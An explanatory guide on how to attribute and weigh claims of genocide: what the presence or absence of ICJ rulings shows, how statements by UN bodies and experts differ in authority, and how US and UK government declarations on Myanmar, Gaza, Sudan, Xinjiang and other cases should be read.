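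The claim that a court would have ruled by now is the weaker of the two. A court can rule that an event was genocide only if someone brings a case, the court has jurisdiction, enough evidence survives, and the judges find the intent proven. If any of these conditions hasn't been met by the time a user asks, there is no such ruling, even if a genocide occurred.

The Genocide Convention doesn't support the stronger view, held by some people, that an event isn't genocide until a court rules that it is. The Convention defines genocide by acts and intent, and it obliges states to prevent genocide, which they could never do if genocide began only with a judgment years after the killings. A ruling does create legal consequences, such as a duty to pay compensation, but it doesn't turn past killings into genocide. In November 2026, the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017.

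### A case that is still pending: South Africa v. Israel

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2023 | South Africa files the case |
| 28 October 2024 | South Africa files its memorial, the main written argument |
| 12 March 2026 | Israel files its counter-memorial, originally due on 28 July 2025 |
| 22 November 2027 | South Africa's reply is due |
| 22 May 2029 | Israel's rejoinder is due |
| No date set | Hearings, then the judgment |

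Both sides have slowed the case down. Israel twice asked for more time to answer, and the Court agreed, according to the South African Presidency. South Africa then asked for a second round of written arguments, which Israel called unnecessary. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* says South Africa cited the complexity of the case, the length of Israel's filing, and Israel's objections to the Court's jurisdiction and to the admissibility of the claim. The filing is about 1,000 pages long, according to The Jerusalem Post, which expects no hearings before late 2029. Hürriyet Daily News says a final ruling is unlikely before 2030.

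Israel's Foreign Ministry posted on X that the case "is collapsing" because South Africa had asked for another 18 months, as The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case* reports. A party might ask for more time because its case is weak, or because it has to answer 1,000 pages. The South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* points out that every earlier case under the Genocide Convention also had a second round. South Africa was still pursuing the case in August 2026, when it sent the Court a dossier on Israel's alleged breaches of the interim orders, according to *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), a statement from its foreign ministry (DIRCO). The timetable can't reflect the judges' view of the merits, which they had not yet considered when the new deadlines came out, as the Mail & Guardian's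 *ICJ sets next phase of South Africa’s Gaza genocide case* (2026) notes.

A pending case can also end without an answer. If the judges uphold Israel's objection to their jurisdiction, they will never decide whether Israel committed genocide. In a related case, Nicaragua accuses Germany of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza by supporting Israel. Germany asked the judges in September 2026 to throw that case out, also for lack of jurisdiction, according to the news agency AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

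### A state that the Court cannot judge: China

No state can take China to the ICJ under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Uyghurs unless China agrees. When China ratified the Convention in April 1983, it made a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty it is joining. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, China declared that it "does not consider itself bound by article IX", which sends disputes to the ICJ. Britain objected a few months later, but the Court gives effect to such reservations.

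The International Criminal Court (ICC) could not easily take the case either, because China is not a member and could veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to refer it there. A national court could try an individual, as Germany tried Nikola Jorgić, but it would generally need to be able to arrest the suspect.

The ICJ would therefore have made no ruling on the Uyghurs whether or not China had committed genocide, so the lack of a ruling is not evidence either way. Myanmar made reservations to two other articles in 1956 but none to Article IX, which is why The Gambia could sue it. If Myanmar had made the same reservation as China, the Court could not have ruled on the killings there.

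### A case removed from the list: Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the Convention by supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary organisation at war with Sudan's army. Sudan alleged that these forces were murdering, raping and expelling the Masalit, a people who live mainly in West Darfur. Two months later the Court removed the case from its list.

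The UAE made a reservation to Article IX when it joined the Convention in 2005. Sudan argued that the wording was too vague to exclude the Court's jurisdiction, and that a reservation excluding it would be incompatible with the Convention's purpose. In their order, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2025), the judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that the reservation ruled out one way of settling disputes and left the UAE's duties concerning genocide intact. They refused interim measures by fourteen votes to two, but voted to remove the case altogether by only nine to seven.

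The judges wrote that they were barred from "taking any position on the merits", and that states remain responsible for their acts whether or not they accept the Court's jurisdiction. The National's *UAE welcomes ICJ ruling to dismiss Sudan case* (2025) reported the first point. Another Emirati newspaper ran the headline *World Court rejects Sudan claims as baseless, UAE welcomes ruling* (2025), although the article's first sentence correctly attributes the dismissal to a lack of jurisdiction. A model that retrieved only the headline could easily output the false claim that the Court had examined Sudan's accusation and found it baseless.

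Even a full victory for the UAE would not have settled whether genocide occurred, because the case was about the UAE's responsibility. The Rapid Support Forces could have committed genocide without the UAE being liable for it.

### A court that declined the question: Perinçek v. Switzerland

Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland in 2005, and a Swiss court convicted him for it. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in October 2015, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

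The majority in Perinçek v. Switzerland wrote that they did not need to decide whether the massacres and deportations of Armenians from 1915 onwards were genocide, and that they had no authority to give a binding answer. They ruled that Perinçek's statement was protected speech, which isn't evidence that it was true, because a person can have a right to make a false statement. The seven dissenting judges called the genocide a clearly established historical fact, but a model shouldn't present their opinion as the court's finding.

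### Events older than the law

In October 1904 Lothar von Trotha, who commanded German troops in what is now Namibia, proclaimed that his troops would shoot every Herero found within the colony's borders. Lemkin coined the word "genocide" forty years later, and the United Nations Genocide Convention came into force on 12 January 1951. The ICJ held in 2015 that the Convention doesn't bind a state for what it did before joining, and everyone a criminal court could have tried is dead. No court can now rule on von Trotha's campaign under the Convention, however clear his proclamation was.

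The states that adopted the Convention recognised in its preamble that genocide had inflicted great losses "at all periods of history", including before the Convention existed.

### When judges rule that intent was not proved

Croatia's failed claim of 2015 is different because the judges examined the full evidence and decided that it didn't prove an intent to destroy the group. A model should count that decision as evidence against genocide, but the evidence is limited. Under the ICJ's only-reasonable-inference test, judges can reject a claim they think is probably true. The accused state also often controls the documents that might have proved its intent. A finding of "not proved" therefore covers some events that were genocide as well as events that were not.

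### How much should silence change an estimate?

In this invented example, there are 1,000 genocides and 1,000 other mass atrocities, so an event picked at random has a 50% chance of being genocide. After three years, courts have found genocide in 50 of the genocides (5%) and, wrongly, in 5 of the other atrocities (0.5%). That leaves 950 genocides and 995 other atrocities without such a ruling. If all you know about an event is that no court has called it genocide, the chance that it was one is 950 ÷ 1,945, or about 49%.

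The estimate barely moves because silence is almost equally common in both groups. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, makes this precise:

odds after silence = odds before × (share of genocides without a ruling ÷ share of other atrocities without a ruling)

Here the odds start at 1 and the fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.955. Other invented figures give very different results:

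- If a court has no jurisdiction, it is silent in every case, the fraction is 1 and the estimate stays at 50%.
- If courts had recognised 90% of genocides after thirty years, only 100 would lack a ruling, against 995 other atrocities, and silence would cut the estimate to about 9%.
- If judges who heard the full evidence rejected half of all true claims and 98% of false ones, a rejection would cut it to about 34%.

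The lack of a ruling is therefore evidence against genocide only where a court would probably have ruled if genocide had occurred. It is more informative when a prosecutor brings charges but leaves out genocide, because the prosecutor has looked at the evidence and chosen other crimes. The ICC's warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, for instance, don't include genocide. Such an omission is still fairly weak evidence, since prosecutors may leave out a charge that would be hard to prove, and a court can add genocide later, as the ICC did for Omar al-Bashir.

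### The day before the Myanmar judgment

The lack of a ruling does not show that no genocide occurred. On 19 November 2026, the ICJ held that Myanmar's army had committed genocide against the Rohingya nine years earlier. No international court had ruled this before. Anyone who took the lack of a ruling as proof would have said on 18 November that the killings were not genocide, although the facts about them were the same.

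The court had not yet ruled, and the reason was public. According to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, The Gambia had filed the case in November 2019, the judges had been deliberating since 29 January 2026, and on 3 November they had announced the date of the judgment. Regan reports that the United States and Canada had already called the atrocities genocide.

One case shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. This case was also close. The judges split nine to six, so The Gambia would have lost if two judges in the majority had voted the other way. "The Court has not decided yet" would have been accurate on 18 November whatever the result. Before the ruling, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* handled the uncertainty well by saying that this "could become the first time" that the Court held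 a state liable for committing genocide.

### Reasons to wait for a court

There is a serious case for waiting for a ruling. People accused of a crime are entitled to be presumed innocent until a court has heard their defence, and reports by investigators or campaigners haven't gone through that process. Ko Ko Hlaing, who represented Myanmar at the ICJ, called a UN report "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*. Courthouse News reports that his colleague Christopher Staker warned the judges not to assume that a non-governmental organisation's report proves the fact it is cited to prove. Myanmar lost, but Staker's warning is sound, and the judges did weigh the reports before relying on them.

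Another reason is the gravity of the charge, which is why the ICJ demands such strong evidence. A false accusation can do great harm, as when Russia used one to justify invading Ukraine. A model that affirmed every accusation backed by a confident source could have helped spread Russia's.

Waiting for a ruling also gives governments and editors a rule they can apply to friends and enemies alike. Britain's government leaves the question to courts. News agencies often do something similar by attributing the claim. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), presents genocide in Myanmar as the Court's finding and genocide in Gaza as an accusation that Israel "vehemently denies".

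These are good reasons to withhold a verdict, but they don't support denying that genocide occurred. The presumption of innocence protects a person from punishment before conviction, but it doesn't require anyone to conclude that the crime never took place. In 2018, a Guatemalan court acquitted a former intelligence chief but still found that the army had committed genocide.

The rule also treats states unequally. The ICJ will probably rule on the genocide allegation against Israel in the early 2030s, unless the objection to jurisdiction succeeds, but it may never rule on the allegations against China or the UAE. A model that said "not genocide" in the meantime would reward states for avoiding the Court's jurisdiction.

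### "Not yet decided" and "not genocide"

Suppose a user asks in late November 2026 whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. These two answers are constructed illustrations:

- "No. No court has found that Israel committed genocide."
- "No court has decided this. South Africa's case at the ICJ is still pending, and a judgment is unlikely before 2030."

The first answer gives a reason that is true but can't support its verdict. It would also be a mistake to treat the existence of a case as proof of genocide. The second answer is accurate but covers only the courts.

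"Not yet decided" is false about Croatia's claim, which the ICJ decided in 2015, and misleading about the Uyghurs, because "yet" suggests that a judgment is coming. A better answer about the Uyghurs would be, "The ICJ has not ruled on this and cannot do so under the Genocide Convention unless China agrees, so the lack of a ruling is not evidence for or against genocide."

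## Which United Nations body said what?

On 13 February 2026 the UN's human rights office reported that a Sudanese paramilitary group had committed war crimes and possible crimes against humanity when it captured the city of El Fasher, according to UN Geneva (2026). Six days later a UN fact-finding mission published a report on the same events with "hallmarks of genocide" in its title. A model could answer "the UN found war crimes" or "the UN found signs of genocide" and cite a UN document for either.

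The claim that "the UN found genocide" is usually ambiguous because the UN includes states that vote on resolutions, officials who answer to the Secretary-General, independent experts, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ). They have different mandates and use different evidence, and some have no authority to decide whether genocide took place.

### Who appoints each body and whom it speaks for

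The Human Rights Council, made up of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, creates most UN inquiries. It set up the mission on Sudan in October 2023 (Mishra, *Sudan*, 2026). The mission has three independent members (UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan, 2025), and its chair is Mohamed Chande Othman, a Tanzanian judge. A Council vote to create an inquiry is not a vote for the inquiry's later conclusions.

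UN inquiries normally use the lower "reasonable grounds" standard, which requires enough reliable information to convince a careful person. Investigators interview witnesses, but no defence lawyer cross-examines those witnesses. The conclusions are also the investigators' own. When the UN refugee agency republished the paper on Gaza by the UN Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, it added a disclaimer that its views did not necessarily reflect those of the UN or its member states.

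A special rapporteur is an unpaid expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to monitor a country or a subject. Rapporteurs write in a personal capacity and have no common standard of proof. In March 2024 Francesca Albanese, the rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, wrote that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had reached the threshold of genocide in Gaza. The sentence "The UN said in March 2024 that Israel was committing genocide" attributes her conclusion to the whole organisation. The Council's own commission reached a similar conclusion a year and a half later.

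The human rights office (OHCHR) consists of UN staff under the High Commissioner for Human Rights, currently Volker Türk. OHCHR explains in a report on Sudan that its worldwide mandate comes from a General Assembly resolution. It speaks for part of the UN's administration but not for the member states, and it generally uses a "reasonable grounds" standard.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has repeatedly said that it is for courts to determine whether an event is genocide. Under the 2004 letter that set out the role, his special adviser on the prevention of genocide warns of danger and does not determine whether genocide has occurred. A model that changes "the UN's genocide adviser warned of a risk" to "the UN's genocide adviser found genocide" attributes a decision to the adviser that the adviser has no authority to make.

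General Assembly resolutions express the views of the states that vote for them, and the Assembly applies no standard of proof. In December 1982 it declared the massacre of Palestinians in Sabra and Shatila, in Beirut, to be "an act of genocide", by 123 votes to none with 22 abstentions. Several delegates objected that the term was legally wrong, and no court had examined the question. In May 2024 the Assembly created an annual day of remembrance for the Srebrenica genocide, with 84 states in favour, 19 against and 68 abstaining. Both the ICTY and the ICJ had already ruled that the massacre was genocide, so the divided vote mostly reflects governments' views of the resolution and is little evidence about the massacre itself.

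Five of the Security Council's 15 members can veto its resolutions. In 2015 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have condemned the Srebrenica massacre as genocide, although the ICTY, a tribunal the Council itself had created, had ruled it genocide eleven years earlier. The Council's failure to pass such a resolution is therefore poor evidence that no genocide occurred.

### Myanmar in 2018 and 2019

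The fact-finding mission on Myanmar reached two conclusions about genocide, a year apart. The first, in August 2018, was that there was enough information to justify investigating and prosecuting senior army officers for genocide against the Rohingya, so that a court could decide whether they were guilty. The mission's three experts named the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other generals.

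In September 2019 the experts found reasonable grounds to conclude that there was a "strong inference of genocidal intent" on the part of the state. They also warned of a serious risk that genocide might happen again to the Rohingya who remained in the country.

The 2018 report recommended prosecuting Myanmar's generals for genocide, leaving a court to decide whether they had committed it. The report is often inaccurately summarized as "the UN found that Myanmar's generals committed genocide". The ICJ's later judgment doesn't make that summary accurate, because it was against the state, not the generals.

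### Xinjiang in 2022

The human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, on 31 August 2022. It concluded that China's arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It also reported credible signs that officials had violated reproductive rights by using coercion to enforce birth limits. Preventing births can be an act of genocide, but the office made no finding of genocide.

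China rejected the assessment as disinformation. That October, within six weeks of the assessment's release, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating it.

It is false that the UN found genocide in Xinjiang. It is also misleading to say that the UN investigated and found none, because its human rights office did not announce that it had considered the charge and rejected it.

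### Gaza in September 2025

The commission on Gaza stated its conclusion without hedging. The Human Rights Council had set it up on 27 May 2021, more than two years before the war, according to the human rights organisation Alkarama. The commission's analysis covers 7 October 2023 to 31 July 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 UNHRC Commission of Inquiry report on Gaza genocide*.

The UN Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) concludes "on reasonable grounds" that Israeli authorities and forces committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except transferring children. The commissioners treated statements by Israeli officials as direct evidence of intent and the conduct of the war as circumstantial evidence. They found that an intent to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group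 was the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole. They held Israel responsible for committing genocide, failing to prevent it and failing to punish it, and found that President Isaac Herzog, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant had incited it.

The paper's genocide finding covers only Palestinians in Gaza. The commissioners raised a "serious concern" that the same intent extended to the West Bank, but made no finding about it. They also asked the ICC's prosecutor to consider adding genocide to the existing arrest warrants, which they had no power to do themselves.

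Israel's foreign ministry called the report distorted and false, accused the three commissioners of acting for Hamas, and demanded that the commission be abolished. It argued that the report relied on Hamas's falsehoods and that Hamas was the party that had attempted genocide, on 7 October 2023. The complaint about evidence deserves more weight than the attack on the commissioners' motives, which doesn't address their reasoning. Israel had not let the commission in, and the commissioners were still asking for access in their recommendations, so they worked without the military records that might have supported or undermined Israel's explanation of its conduct. Israel is partly responsible for that gap because it refused access, but the ICJ could still rule differently with fuller evidence.

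The United Nations (2025) press release opens with the statement that Israel has committed genocide and attributes it to the commission in the same sentence. A model that omits the attribution presents the conclusion of three experts as the position of 193 member states. The answer also needs a date, because the UN Human Rights Council asks the commission to report every year and listed a further report for its June 2026 session.

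### El Fasher: from evidence to conclusion

El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), at war with the army since April 2023, besieged the city for 18 months and captured it around 26 October 2025. On 14 November the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution without a vote asking its existing mission to investigate urgently, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Calls for Urgent Inquiry into Recent Alleged Violations* (2025).

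The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and verified 25 videos, but neither Sudan's government nor the RSF answered its questions. The Mission kept the usual "reasonable grounds" standard, but for genocide it also considered whether there was "clear and fully convincing evidence" and whether an intent to destroy was the only reasonable explanation. It therefore borrowed part of the ICJ's approach, without the Court's hearings or an opposing party.

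They then worked through the three elements of genocide:

1. The Zaghawa and the Fur are ethnic groups that the Convention protects. The mission relied here on earlier ICC decisions in the case against Omar al-Bashir.
2. At least three of the five acts were "overwhelmingly present": killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically. The RSF had cut off food, water and medicine, built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city and killed people who tried to leave.
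3. Genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the RSF's conduct. Survivors reported that fighters asked whether anyone present was Zaghawa and threatened to kill any they found. Women who seemed to be Arab were often spared rape.

An event with all three elements is genocide under the Convention's definition, but the mission formally concluded only that the RSF's acts and inferred intent "present indications pointing to genocide". The report's summary refers to "indicators of a genocidal path", and another passage to "renewed acts of genocide". The legal analysis goes further than the conclusion, perhaps because the experts wanted to leave the final decision to a court, though the report doesn't explain the difference.

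Mona Rishmawi, one of the three experts, told Middle East Eye (*How a UN expert proved the RSF committed genocide in Sudan's el-Fasher*) that the RSF seemed to want to push people out in its earlier attacks on the Masalit in El Geneina, whereas in El Fasher it encircled non-Arab groups and killed them on a massive scale. The same distinction between expelling a group and destroying it mattered in the ICJ's cases.

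A court might still see the evidence differently. The mission found that captors usually released detainees whose families paid a ransom, and a defence lawyer could argue that the fighters were after money. The RSF's leader also publicly told his forces not to harm civilians, although the mission notes that he did so after widespread killings. Neither point alone rules out genocide. Amnesty International also investigated and reached a different finding.

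### What the headlines lost

The experts used stronger wording in speech than in writing. allAfrica's *Sudan* quotes Othman's written statement, which referred to an operation with "the defining characteristics of genocide". At the mission's press conference, recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC*, Rishmawi said, "We reached the point of genocide now." A few days later she told Middle East Eye that "the threshold of genocide has been reached". A model can quote her remarks, but they are not the text that the three experts agreed on.

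News headlines then left out the name of the UN body. JURIST's *UN finds evidence of acts of genocide committed by RSF* is somewhat cautious because it refers to evidence, but "acts of genocide" could mean genocide itself or only acts listed in the Convention.

Sudan Tribune's *UN says RSF committed genocide in El-Fasher takeover* (2026) also omits the caution. A reader of the headline can't tell that the source is a panel of three experts, that they used a lower standard of proof than a court, or that they wrote "indications pointing to genocide". The article's first sentence attributes the finding to an independent mission, but a model that retrieves only the title doesn't get that attribution.

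The Middle East Eye headline also changes the standard of proof. In the headline, a UN expert "proved" genocide, but the article opens by referring to "hallmarks" and quotes Rishmawi on a threshold.

The headline of Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) is as short as the others, but it keeps the hedge "hallmarks" and attributes the finding to a particular UN body. The text names the mission and quotes its formal conclusion.

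### The July report and its summaries

The mission published a supplementary report on El Fasher on 8 July 2026. According to a New Humanitarian article republished by CounterVortex as *UN investigation finds genocide in Sudan*, the report contains new evidence on the abduction and mass rape of women and girls, the role of the RSF's deputy commander, and missing people, who may number in the tens of thousands. As they had in February, the experts found at least three of the listed acts "overwhelmingly present".

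UN News' *‘El Obeid must not become the next crime scene’ warn UN investigators* (2026) summarises the result as atrocities that "bear the markers of genocide". A Reuters report, carried by FBC News as *UN probe says mass killings, rapes, abductions, starvation by Sudan force* (2026), went further and described an intentional policy "amounting to genocide". It also reported that the RSF denies such abuses and accuses its enemies of inventing them. The February report had already concluded that the RSF acted "pursuant to a plan or policy".

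Headlines are a poor guide to whether the mission changed its position. Sudan Tribune reported in a February headline that the RSF had committed genocide, but in July it published *UN Says Sudan Atrocities Bear ‘Markers of Genocide’* (2026), which looks like a retreat. A summary by the justice organisation ICTJ, *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan’s RSF* (2026), shows the opposite shift, from "hallmarks" in February to a July finding that the RSF "committed genocide". A model could read either sequence as a change in the UN's position, though much of the difference comes from the editors' wording.

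Some summaries introduced plain errors:

- Shafaqna's *UN* (2026) blames the "Sudanese armed forces" in its headline. That is the name of the army the RSF is fighting, and the article correctly names the RSF.
- Arab News' *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan’s El-Obeid after finding ‘hallmarks of genocide’* (2026) attributes the markers of genocide to atrocities by "the warring parties", which extends the accusation to both sides. Its headline names only the RSF.
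- Diarra (2026), in *Sudan’s RSF Militia Committed Genocide, UN Probe Finds*, presents 6,000 deaths in 72 hours as part of the probe's finding. At the February press conference, Othman attributed that figure to the human rights office, the body that had reported war crimes and possible crimes against humanity.

A model can also understate the mission's findings. The mission inferred genocidal intent, so it would be false to say, "The UN found only hallmarks of genocide, not genocidal intent." A fair answer would be, "A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2026 that the RSF acted with genocidal intent against the Zaghawa and Fur in El Fasher. Its report of 'indications pointing to genocide' is not a court ruling."

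A model can also go wrong by citing older pages about Darfur against the 2026 mission. In January 2005 a commission that the Secretary-General had appointed at the Security Council's request concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide there, though some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent. That commission examined a different, earlier war, and mainly the conduct of the government and its militias.

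### The Whitaker report of 1985

Writers often cite the Whitaker report as proof that the UN recognised the Armenian genocide. Benjamin Whitaker, a British human rights expert, wrote it for the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a panel of experts two levels below the UN's main political bodies. The panel had asked him to study how to prevent and punish genocide more effectively. In one paragraph he listed the Ottoman massacre of Armenians in 1915–1916 among examples of twentieth-century genocide, along with the German massacre of the Herero and the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia.

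Whitaker's paragraph was part of an argument about the Convention's weaknesses, and he had not led an investigation into 1915. A draft of an earlier UN study of genocide had mentioned the Armenians, but the final version in 1978 left them out after Turkey objected, and Whitaker included them again.

In August 1985 the Sub-Commission "took note" of Whitaker's report, which means it acknowledged the report without endorsing it. It also recorded that its members disagreed about the report's content and proposals. The General Assembly never adopted Whitaker's list of genocides, and in 2000 a UN spokesman said the organisation had not approved or endorsed any report that called the killings of Armenians genocide.

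The report is good evidence that a UN-appointed expert considered the killings genocide, but it does not show that the UN did. The Sub-Commission did not endorse the description, but this is not evidence against genocide, because it did not examine the events and reject the description.

### Accurate and inaccurate short forms

The short forms in the last two columns are constructed illustrations.

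| Body | Document | Finding | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Whitaker, rapporteur of a UN sub-commission | Study of genocide, 1985 | Lists the massacre of Armenians as an example of genocide | "A UN-appointed expert called it genocide." | "The UN recognised the Armenian genocide." |
| Commission on Darfur | Report, January 2005 | No government policy of genocide; individuals may have had genocidal intent | "A UN commission found no government policy of genocide." | "The UN ruled out genocide in Darfur." |
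| Mission on Myanmar | Report, August 2018 | Enough information to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide | "A UN mission called for generals to be prosecuted for genocide." | "The UN found the generals guilty." |
| Mission on Myanmar | Report, September 2019 | "Strong inference of genocidal intent" on the part of the state | "A UN mission inferred genocidal intent." | "A UN court ruled in 2019 that Myanmar committed genocide." |
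| Human rights office | Xinjiang assessment, August 2022 | Possible crimes against humanity | "The UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity." | "The UN found genocide in Xinjiang." |
| Commission on Gaza | Legal analysis, September 2025 | Israel is responsible for committing genocide, "on reasonable grounds" | "A UN commission concluded that Israel committed genocide." | "The UN's member states declared it genocide." |
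| Human rights office | El Fasher report, 13 February 2026 | War crimes and possible crimes against humanity | "The UN human rights office reported war crimes." | "The UN rejected the charge of genocide." |
| Mission on Sudan | El Fasher report, 19 February 2026 | Genocidal intent; "indications pointing to genocide" | "A UN mission inferred genocidal intent and reported hallmarks of genocide." | "The UN ruled that Sudan committed genocide." |

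## What does a government's or parliament's declaration of genocide prove?

A declaration of genocide by a government or parliament proves what that body's position was when it made the declaration. Whether it is also good evidence of genocide depends on who investigated beforehand and what the government stood to gain or lose by using the word. This matters for language models because experiments have found that they tend to favour claims attributed to governments.

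### How the US State Department decides

No law obliges a state to declare genocide, and most states seldom do. The United States does it more often. Buchwald and Keith (2019), in *By Any Other Name*, a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that the State Department had no written procedure, only a routine that had developed since the 1990s:

1. The department's policy and intelligence staff collect and analyse information about the violence. Sometimes investigators also interview refugees.
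2. The department's lawyers compare the facts with the Genocide Convention's definition.
3. The secretary of state decides whether to say publicly that genocide has occurred.

The US State Department's review usually takes months: about five for Darfur and as many as sixteen for Islamic State. Why officials examine one atrocity and not another is less clear, but Buchwald and Keith, who both worked at the department, point to the gravity of the crimes, pressure from advocates, and senior officials' views of how a declaration would affect other American interests. Even if the department's lawyers apply the definition carefully, politics affects which cases they review. Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning, because the department has released only some of its memoranda.

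Officials have also avoided the word when they feared its consequences. During the Bosnian war, senior officials expected it to create pressure for action they didn't want to take, so they settled on the phrase "acts of genocide". They used the same phrase about Rwanda in 1994, though there was no real doubt that it was genocide, and dropped the words "acts of" only under pressure. A model that treated their hesitation as evidence against genocide would have been wrong.

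John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, writes in *What the 'Genocide' Label Means for U.S. Foreign Policy* that the department's lawyers have tended to read the Convention strictly. American law counts part of a group as "substantial" only if it is so numerous that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within the country. The ICTY, by contrast, also considered Srebrenica's strategic position and prominence.

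### Five American determinations

| Year | Secretary of state | Who committed genocide, according to the US | Courts and UN inquiries since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Colin Powell | Sudan's government and the Janjaweed militias, in Darfur | A UN commission found no government policy of genocide (2005); the ICC charged Omar al-Bashir with genocide (2010) |
| 2016 | John Kerry | Islamic State, against Yazidis, Christians and others | German and Swedish courts convicted members of genocide against Yazidis |
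| 2021 | Mike Pompeo | China, against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups | No court ruling; the UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity (2022) |
| 2022 | Antony Blinken | Myanmar's military, against the Rohingya | The ICJ found Myanmar responsible for genocide (2026) |
| 2025 | Antony Blinken | Members of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and allied militias, in Sudan | A UN mission inferred genocidal intent from later killings in El Fasher (2026) |

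Powell sent a team to interview Darfuri refugees in Chad before he announced his conclusion. The UN commission that reported a few months later also investigated, but disagreed with him about the government's intent. If a model cites only one of them, readers won't learn that they disagreed.

In the case of Islamic State, officials relied on intelligence and on the group's public statements of its aims. The group was particularly explicit about its intent towards the Yazidis, and the main dispute was over whether to include Christians and other groups, as Kerry did. The German and Swedish convictions concern Yazidis, so a model shouldn't cite them as confirming his whole statement.

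Pompeo announced the Uyghur determination on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, and the Biden administration kept it. Buchwald told a US government commission that year that, on the predominant legal view, trying to erase a group's identity is not genocide (*Ending Genocide*, 2021). In the Uyghur case, mass detention and pressure to abandon a religion could show only that aim. Coerced birth control is stronger evidence of genocide, though it doesn't prove the intent on its own.

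China denies committing genocide against the Uyghurs, and no court has ruled on the charge. If a user asks whether the Uyghurs are victims of genocide, a model can report the US government's determination that they are, but shouldn't present it as a legal ruling.

VOA's *Genocide in Sudan* quotes Blinken's conclusion that "members of the RSF and allied militias have committed genocide". He announced it on 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before leaving office. Medill's *Trump administration says killings in Sudan are genocide* (2025) reports that the Trump administration at first declined to say whether it agreed, then reaffirmed the finding on 16 April. In between, Nathaniel Raymond of Yale University, whose laboratory had worked with the State Department on Sudan, said only that the old policy "hasn't been formally contradicted yet".

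A model can easily confuse the two determinations on Sudan. In 2004 Powell accused the government, while in 2025 Blinken accused the RSF, which was fighting the government. The UN mission's report on El Fasher doesn't straightforwardly confirm Blinken's finding. Raymond told Medill that the finding was based on the 2023 massacres in El Geneina, and the RSF captured El Fasher nine months after Blinken spoke.

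### Determinations, motions and laws

An executive determination is the position of the government that makes it. The next government can repeat it, drop it or, as in early 2025, leave its own position unclear.

A parliamentary motion records what a majority of legislators think and usually doesn't bind the government. In April 2021 Britain's House of Commons passed a motion calling the treatment of the Uyghurs genocide, but the British government did not adopt that view. It is therefore accurate to write that British MPs voted to call it genocide, but not that Britain recognised it as genocide.

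A law lasts until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down, and it can have practical effects. France recognised the Armenian genocide by law in 2001. US Senator Claiborne Pell introduced a bill after Iraq's attacks on its Kurdish population in the 1980s. Buchwald and Keith report that it would have imposed sanctions until the president certified that Iraq was not committing genocide. Even a law that recognises a genocide isn't a court judgment, because legislators don't hear a defence or apply a standard of proof.

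Weaker statements can be mistaken for a government's or parliament's declaration. FDD's *State Department Calls Out Genocide in Sudan* (2025) notes that Senator Jim Risch introduced a resolution on the RSF nearly a year before Blinken's announcement, but introducing a resolution doesn't make it the Senate's position. In April 2022 President Biden called Russia's war in Ukraine genocide, and RUSI's *Calling Genocide by its Name* treats the remark as part of a deliberate foreign policy. But Bellinger's list of findings by secretaries of state doesn't include Ukraine, so a model should attribute the claim to Biden.

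### Britain's policy of waiting for a court

In *Genocide Convention*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Stephen Doughty (2025) gave the British government's position that a formal determination of genocide is for "a competent national or international court, rather than for governments or non-judicial bodies". Three months later David Lammy (2025), then foreign secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that "the Government has not concluded" that Israel was acting with intent to destroy a group.

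The New Statesman (2025) reported this as a conclusion that Israel's actions did not constitute genocide, and suggested that ministers had abandoned their policy. That reading goes beyond Lammy's words, because a government that has not concluded that intent exists may have found none or may be undecided. A model that retrieved only the magazine's account could wrongly answer, "The UK has determined that Israel is not committing genocide."

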